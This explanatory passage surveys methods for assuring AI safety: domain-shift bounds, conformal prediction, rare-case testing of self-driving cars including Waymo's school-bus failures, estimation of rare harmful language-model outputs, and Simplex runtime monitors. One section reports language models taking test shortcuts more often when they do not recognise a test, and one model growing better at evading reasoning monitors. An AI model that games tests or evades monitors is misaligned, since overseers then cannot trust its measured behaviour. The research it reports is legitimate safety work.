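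Local records of that kind cost money, because someone has to determine the right answer for each patient. It would be much cheaper to predict performance at a new hospital from its unlabelled images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues worked out how far this is possible. They call the place with labelled data the source domain, S, and the new place the target domain, T. With unlimited unlabelled data, their result is:

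ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The classifier h can be any member of a set H, such as all networks with a particular design. Its error rates in the two domains are ε_S(h) and ε_T(h), and engineers can measure ε_S(h) with ordinary tests.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the inputs in S and T differ in ways that affect classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers may disagree with each other more often in S than in T, or less often, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest such difference over all pairs. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so unlabelled cases are enough to estimate this term.

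The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in S and T that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both S and T.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h errs on a target case, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + (how often h and h* disagree in T)

The classifiers h and h* disagree in T at most ½ d more often than in S. In S, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding ε_T(h*), the error of h* in T, gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ. If the source error is 2 per cent, ½ d is 3 per cent and λ is 1 per cent, then h errs on at most 6 per cent of cases in the new domain.

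In practice, the distance is usually larger. Ben-David and colleagues suggest approximating this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it separates them easily, they are far apart. Zech's networks could tell Mount Sinai inputs from NIH inputs almost perfectly. For networks like those, ½ d is therefore close to 1, and the bound is true but useless because it allows an error rate of nearly 100 per cent. The distance counts every difference that some pair of classifiers could react to, including a metal token, whether or not that difference causes the classifier in question to make mistakes.

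The theorem adds an allowance for sampling error when the number of unlabelled cases is finite. This allowance is about 7 percentage points even with a million cases from each domain and a very simple set of classifiers, one with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 10.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

Better statistics might tighten the first two terms, but estimating λ requires some correct labels from the target domain, because λ includes ε_T(h*), an error rate in that domain. Engineers usually assume that λ is small because people agree about what pneumonia looks like. This is often reasonable, but it is a medical judgement that unlabelled scans cannot confirm.

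*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how badly the assumption can fail. A version of its example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 999. The source domain is the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target domain is the even numbers, all labelled 1. Each classifier has a threshold and answers 1 for numbers below it and 0 for the rest.

Two such classifiers disagree on one stretch of the number line. The counts of odd and even numbers in any stretch differ by at most one in 500, so ½ d is only 0.2 per cent. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors in the source domain but is always wrong in the target domain. λ accounts for the other 99.8 per cent of the target error, because the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two domains gets every odd number right but only one even number.

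This example satisfies the covariate shift assumption, because no number has one label in the source domain and another in the target domain. Covariate shift can therefore be less harmless than it sounds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues explain that the assumption concerns identical inputs, and in a large domain a new input is hardly ever identical to one in the training data. For example, a hospital's next X-ray will not match any earlier X-ray pixel for pixel.

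They then prove that a cleverer learning method would not help. Suppose the even numbers are either all labelled 1 or all labelled 0. An algorithm that receives labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers gets exactly the same data in both situations, so it cannot tell them apart. Every answer that is right in one situation is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100 per cent. In at least one of the situations, it therefore has at least a 50 per cent chance of getting at least half the cases wrong, however much data of the same kind it receives.

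The general theorems apply to any algorithm that learns without labels from the target domain. Assuming covariate shift and similar inputs does not guarantee success, and neither does assuming covariate shift and a small λ. The bound implies that similar inputs and a small λ together do guarantee success, without assuming covariate shift.

These are worst cases, and in practice odd and even numbers rarely need different labels. Two X-rays that look alike to a radiologist usually show the same thing, which is presumably why adaptation often works. But anyone who relies on this is making an assumption about the world and should state it in the safety case. The alternative is to get labels. In the example with odd and even numbers, one labelled even number would be enough. A hospital would need more, perhaps a few hundred of its own cases, but it could then measure the error rate directly and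 would not need the bound.

Many engineers try to adapt by reweighting, which means counting a training case more heavily if cases like it are common in the target domain. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples in which reweighting has opposite effects. The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold for the whole source domain is 0.7, and the classifier answers 0 above it, so it answers 0 to every target case. A reweighted classifier gives most weight to the source cases above 0.9 and answers 1.

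Reweighting reduces the error rate from 100 per cent to zero if the labels are the same in the target domain, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if the labels above 0.9 have switched to 0, and the engineer has the same data in both cases.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to let the system give several possible answers when it is unsure, and to guarantee that the right one is usually among them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s onwards, does this for any model, even a poor one. In its simplest form, an engineer who wants the right answer to be included 90 per cent of the time proceeds as follows:

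1. Train the model, and keep back some labelled cases that it has never been trained on, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to that answer.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration case, and sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 90th score as the cut-off. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
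5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

A clear scan might yield "pneumonia" alone, and a blurred one "pneumonia or heart failure". A weak model produces long lists because its scores for correct answers are often high, which raises the cut-off.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking by score, however the model works. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90, and whenever it is, the method includes the correct answer.

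The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over new cases. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital could easily end up, by chance, with a cut-off that covers 87 per cent of its patients. With 999, the typical deviation from 90 per cent falls from about 3 percentage points to about 1.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of patient. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95 per cent of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45 per cent of the rest. The overall figure is exactly 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds, but it is of very little use to someone in the smaller group.

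Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups beforehand and have labelled cases from each. For 90 per cent coverage, a group needs at least nine calibration cases before the method can exclude anything, and for 99 per cent it needs at least 99. Engineers cannot keep dividing the groups until every patient has a personal guarantee. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that this fails for predictions of a number, such as blood pressure, when the inputs vary continuously. Any method that guarantees the stated coverage at every possible input, without assumptions about the data, must then give infinitely wide ranges almost everywhere.

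When coverage is uneven, the average also depends on how common each condition is. If the sets for the car's vision system contain the right answer in 90.5 per cent of clear cases and 40 per cent of foggy ones, overall coverage is 90 per cent when fog makes up 1 per cent of cases and about 75 per cent when it makes up 30 per cent.

### Repairs for known and bounded shifts

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Their method weights each calibration case by the ratio of its frequency in the new domain to that in the old one, then finds the cut-off from the weighted scores. When fog rises from 1 to 30 per cent of cases, each foggy case is weighted by 30 and each clear case by about 0.7. Average coverage then returns to at least 90 per cent, although coverage in fog alone may still be lower.

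The method needs the correct weights, which engineers usually have to estimate from unlabelled data. It also needs P(y | x) to stay the same. If it changes, the method can fail in the same way as the reweighted classifier, and again engineers cannot detect the failure from the unlabelled data. Every kind of case in the new domain must also have had some chance of appearing in the old one. If the calibration set could never have included fog, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

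Even when the weights are correct, reweighting greatly reduces the effective amount of data. If 10 of 1,000 calibration images are foggy, this reweighting gives those 10 images 30 per cent of the influence on the cut-off, and the full set becomes only about as informative as 105 equally weighted images.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2023) deal with shifts that can't be described so exactly. Their method also uses weights, but engineers fix them in advance, for example by giving more weight to recent cases. They prove that coverage can fall below a target such as 90 per cent by no more than an amount that depends on how far the calibration cases differ from the new one. For independent cases with equal weights, the loss is at most twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the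 new ones.

If fog rises from 1 to 2 per cent and nothing else changes, that distance is 0.01, so coverage is still at least 88 per cent. If fog rises to 30 per cent, the distance is 0.29 and the guaranteed minimum is 32 per cent, far below the 75 per cent in the example. The theorem holds even when conditions change a lot, but engineers need an upper limit on the distance to calculate the guaranteed minimum. The distance depends on answers as well as inputs, so they can't get that limit from unlabelled data, and someone who knows the hospital or the coast has to justify it.

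### When a model recognises the test

Some operating conditions, such as fog around a self-driving car, do not depend on whether the system is being tested. But tests of language models often contain signs that they are tests, and a model's behaviour can depend on those signs. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It creates a shift between testing and use that would exist even if the tasks were otherwise identical.

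Suppose an agent cheats in 7 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 34 per cent of the others. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 10 per cent. If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, it will cheat in 34 per cent of runs there.

The figures 7 and 34 come from a real experiment, but the rest of the example is invented. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

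The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2's record gave another reason for suspicion. The model had cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across a larger set of such traps, about a third of the rate of the next best model, yet it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring.

Several AI models have shown signs of evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *I think you're testing me*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, according to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, described similar findings by Neo Research about Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the behaviour is not unique to one company's training.

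At OpenAI, the problem has grown as test scores have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a new test, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It told readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

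OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. According to the highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about as well on most alignment tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore indicate a decline in alignment, since the tests have become more misleading. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the scores alone cannot show how much of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Counting the runs in which a model writes about being tested cannot show this either, because a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

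In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and telling it something false lowered the rate. The gaps between tests and real use were also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

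This may also explain why one added sentence had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence announced a test and also revealed that the test measured behaviour. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, evaluation awareness can raise or lower a test score, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed margin.

None of the methods for ordinary shifts works well when a model can recognise tests. Reweighting needs test cases that resemble real use, and testers have none if the model recognises every test. Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between two domains by training a classifier to tell them apart, and here the model under test can already tell tests from real use.

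Testers can remove the signs that a model is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a December report in The Decoder, advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its staff's real use of its coding agent. If a model could not distinguish a simulated task from a real one, it could not adapt its behaviour to the test. But each new model may detect inconsistencies that the last one missed, so testers cannot assume that an environment realistic enough for one model will be realistic enough for the next.

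OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs automated auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen report that the company has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This lets it measure the shift instead of making assumptions about it, much as a hospital does when it labels its own scans, but only once the model is doing real work.

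## Rare cases and what testing never meets

A rare case, often called an edge case, is a situation so infrequent that training and testing may include few or no examples of it. Testing can miss it even when conditions have not changed. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million journeys, and a tester draws 10,000 journeys at random from exactly the traffic a self-driving car will meet in use. There is a 99 per cent chance that the sample doesn't include the situation. This problem differs from distribution shift, which arises only when the mix of cases changes.

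Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares rare cases to lottery prizes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A record of a million tickets in Powerball, an American lottery, would almost certainly contain no grand prize, because each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning it. The risk of dying in a car crash over one mile is roughly the chance of winning that prize with three tickets.

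A low failure rate in ordinary use does not limit the failure rate under attack, because attackers use adversarial inputs, which are chosen or constructed to make a system fail. Ordinary users might type a certain string of words once in a billion messages, but an attacker who discovers that it makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions can send it every minute and publish it for others.

### The heavy tail

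Many developers of driverless cars have worked by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Koopman objected in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that there may be too many different rare cases for this to work. Each one is very unlikely, but together they happen often. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

Suppose there are 10,000 types of situation that a car cannot handle, and each occurs on average once per ten million miles. The car then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. The chance that a given type turns up at least once in a million miles is:

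1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A million miles of driving therefore reveals about 950 of the 10,000 types. If the developer fixes all of these perfectly, about 9,050 remain, and the car meets one every 1,105 miles instead of every 1,000.

This particular tail does come to an end. After 100 million miles the developer would probably have found every type, and Waymo has already driven more than that. The harder version has types at many levels of rarity. Suppose there are 100 types that each occur once per 100,000 miles, 1,000 that occur once per million, 10,000 that occur once per ten million and 100,000 that occur once per 100 million. Each group produces one surprise per 1,000 miles, so the car starts with four:

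| Miles driven, with every surprise fixed | Surprises per 1,000 miles that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 1.3 |
| 100 million | 0.4 |

From 100,000 miles onwards, each further reduction of about one surprise per 1,000 miles requires driving ten times as far. Nobody knows how many more groups real roads would add to the list.

Koopman expects a very long list because ordinary things combine in unusual ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are surely in the training data. Just 200 such features give 1.3 million combinations of three.

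However, the calculation treats every type as a separate problem. A network that learns to handle one flooded street may handle others too, so a single fix could remove many types at once. A car can also get through a situation it was never trained on by slowing down and keeping its distance. Waymo's cars presumably meet surprises all the time, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The calculation estimates how long surprises will keep coming, but not how many will end in a crash. Surprises may also arrive together, as when a power cut in San Francisco put many cars in the same unfamiliar situation.

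Koopman agrees that nobody has to catch every edge case, only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that will take at least a decade, if it can be done at all. He also says that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which is harder to accept. That definition makes it impossible for the claim that edge cases cause such mistakes to be wrong, so a news story about a robotaxi's mistake is no evidence for it.

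### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer can't count the types that have not appeared yet, but can estimate how often new ones will. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N₁ types have appeared exactly once in n observations, the Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁/n

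To see why, take a type with probability p. The probability that it first appears at the nth observation is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and summing this over all types gives the probability that the nth observation is of a new type. The probability that a type appears exactly once in n observations is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because its one appearance can come at any of n places. Summing this over all types gives the expected value of N₁, which is therefore exactly n times the probability that the nth observation is of a new type, for any number of types and any probabilities.

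In the example with 10,000 types, about 905 will turn up exactly once in a million miles. If each mile counts as one observation, the estimate is 905 new surprises per million miles, or one every 1,105 miles. This matches the earlier calculation, but the developer can get it from the driving log without knowing that there are 10,000 types.

The estimate depends on how analysts sort incidents into types. If a child in a yellow raincoat and a child in a red one count as different types, almost every incident will be new. The estimate also measures how often new types occur, not how severe they are, and it misses incidents that nobody noticed. It assumes that the next mile comes from the same mix of conditions as the last million and is driven by the same software.

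### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. These buses are on the road every school day, and Waymo's cars often, but not always, stopped for them correctly. The failure came from an interaction between two parts of the software, which Waymo described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA.

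Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move on when they were blocking a priority vehicle such as a bus. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on September 22.

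NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after an incident in Atlanta. The agency thought other incidents were very likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo found the cause that month and had updated every affected car by November 17. In December the company formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, and declined a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

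Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before this release, so the fault could not have appeared in those miles. In the calculation with 10,000 types, fixes only remove problems, but this update added one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update could invalidate earlier driving experience.

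The violations continued after the update. By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24, the latest on January 12, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Cameras on the buses had recorded them. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026).

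The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January 12 incident. The morning was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

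That does not look like the fault Waymo had fixed, because the car stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer. A fix can completely remove one cause of a failure and leave others in place. Koopman adds that retraining on a case that has already gone wrong may not work either, and cites a report that a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses.

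In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

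The November update clearly did not end the violations, but it could have greatly reduced the rate per bus. Most incidents came after the update, but the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it, and the period since is much longer. Schools were also watching for Waymo's cars by then. Measuring the change in the rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo's figure has a similar weakness, because the months since March include the summer holidays. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the cars now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

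Earlier in 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA reports that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps until it had a permanent remedy. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two more faults. Cars had entered closed motorway lanes, and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This series of faults could come from a heavy tail of rare cases, or from a fairly short list of faults that Waymo has not finished working through.

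### Making rare failures happen more often

Testers don't have to wait for rare cases, because in a simulator they can make them common. They then have to correct for having done so. Importance sampling does this by giving each simulated case x a weight:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the system fails in case x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often x occurs in real use, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the simulation.

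Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of 100,000. A tester makes it do so in half of 1,000 simulated encounters, and the car crashes in 50 of these 500. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. The estimated crash rate is 50/50,000 divided by 1,000, or one crash per million encounters. With ordinary sampling, a million encounters would produce about one crash.

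Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating their total rate. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and tried it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for every improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the most probable ways for the system to fail, which engineers can then examine first.

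Shuo Feng and colleagues applied both ideas to a real car in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the most revealing moments, and used records of ordinary driving to work out how probable each manoeuvre was. To make the training feasible, they cut the long stretches of data in which nothing dangerous could happen. A real automated car then drove on test tracks while its computer received the positions of the simulated traffic. The team estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would allow.

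All these methods need a model of what can happen and how often. In the braking example, if vehicles really brake violently in one encounter out of 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and no number of extra simulations would reveal the mistake. If the simulator contains no ladders, the tester will never find out what the car does when one falls off a lorry. Adaptive stress testing can find combinations of disturbances that no engineer thought of, but it cannot add a new kind of disturbance. Accelerated testing therefore measures rare combinations of known events very well, but it cannot account for rare events that nobody has imagined.

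### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Chatbots receive so many messages that even very rare behaviours can occur often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur 2,500 times a day, but a test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss it.

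In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviour from small tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer on any one attempt its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate this for every prompt, even one that has never produced a harmful answer.

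The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

One forecasting method ranks the test prompts by score, takes the ten highest, and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of its rarity. The line is then extended to prompts too rare to be in the test. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. According to this theory, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel.

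Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 per cent, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 per cent, for the worst in 100,000.

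The test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts with the actual maximum in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates give developers a false sense of security. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

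Some forecasts missed badly. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test, and the test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

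Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions for each substance, because a computer can calculate that in a single step. The same instructions worded differently did not count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

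The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but real use can be millions of times larger. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, so the forecasts help with rare cases but not with new conditions. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Estimating very small probabilities

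Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that counting harmful answers becomes useless when they are rare enough, because the count is almost certain to be zero. Several groups have therefore adapted the methods used for cars. They have one great advantage over car testers, because a language model calculates the probability of every word it might produce. For a given prompt, p(x) is therefore known exactly, and the tester doesn't need a separate model of it.

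Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that trying each request once can miss many that the model will sometimes answer. Of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent when it gave only its most probable answer, but 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts.

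Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their method starts, say, 100 answers and pauses them at intervals. If two seem to be becoming harmful, it might replace them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 2 per cent, and thin out the other 98 to 50. Each copy then continues separately. They prove that the estimate of how often harmful answers occur is right on average whatever rule the method uses to pick out harmful-looking answers, so a poor rule makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

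The probabilities of the rarest events remain very difficult to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the probability that a random input makes a small model choose one particular word, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They could check the estimates because Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had run such models on about four billion inputs. For the rarest words, methods that search through possible inputs often found none that produced the word, so they gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities.

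Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into steps. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of samples. The resulting estimates were less biased but more scattered. They also rely on an approximate model of the network's internal activity, and some were far too low where that model was wrong. The networks tested had at most four layers.

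Even a perfect estimate of the risk from one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk from a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance with the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings.

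From 30 per cent of the reworded requests, the researchers could predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent quite well. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for requests nobody had tested. A developer who wants to know the failure rate in real use still has to know what people will type, and an attacker can try all 25 versions of a request.

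## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

A system can be safe even if its AI component sometimes makes dangerous mistakes, as long as something else corrects them in time. Engineers can then try to guarantee the behaviour of the whole system without proving anything about the AI. They add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and can trigger a fallback, and prove that the monitor and fallback work.

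Falling back safely is easy when sorting a list. Suppose nobody trusts a fast new sorting program. A short verified program can check whether its output is correctly sorted. If the check fails, or the new program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the new program does. A car is harder to protect this way because a monitor cannot undo bad driving after detecting it.

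### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to physical machines. Crenshaw (2008), a former student of Sha's, describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally operates the machine. A simple, verified monitor checks its commands and switches control to a verified fallback controller before they can cause harm. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

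The handover has to come early enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no fallback can save it. Engineers therefore define a set R of what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, and prove three statements about it:

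1. Every state in R is safe.
2. If the fallback acts in any state in R, the next state is also in R.
3. The monitor lets a command from the AI through only if every state that could follow is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts.

If the machine starts in R, it can never leave, because at each step either the AI's command has passed the check or the fallback acts, and both keep the machine in R. The guarantee therefore requires showing that the fallback keeps the machine safe starting from any state in which a switch can occur, including unusual ones.

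This argument holds however the AI chooses its commands, even if they come from a badly trained network or are aimed at crashing the car. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can replace the AI without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose networks, because no one can yet verify such machines completely. But the proof relies on a world model to determine "every state that could follow", so its guarantee may not hold if that model is inaccurate.

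### A monitor that brakes

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is:

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, the car covers another 10 metres at constant speed, for a total of 50 metres.

The speed may not be constant, though, because nobody has proved anything about the AI, and it could be accelerating as hard as it can when the monitor intervenes. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches 21.5 metres per second before the brakes act and needs about 57 metres in total. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, it also has to allow for acceleration until the next check, so it can let the AI continue only if the road is clear for about 60 metres.

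Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. Once the brakes are slowing the car at the rate a, both d and v²/(2a) shrink by v metres per second, so the difference between them stays the same. If d is at least v²/(2a) when braking begins, it is still at least zero when the car stops.

The same rule can deal with some unfamiliar conditions without recognising them. If fog, smoke or dust reduces the sensors' range to 30 metres, the rule limits the car to about 13 metres per second. The monitor needs a reliable measure of that range and a true lower limit on braking, which depends on the grip of the road.

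This proof covers only stationary obstacles. If another car swerves into the gap, the state can leave R without any command from the AI. To cover such cases, engineers have to assume limits on how other vehicles move, as the lane-keeping regulation does. More cautious assumptions cover more cases but make the fallback brake more often when it doesn't need to.

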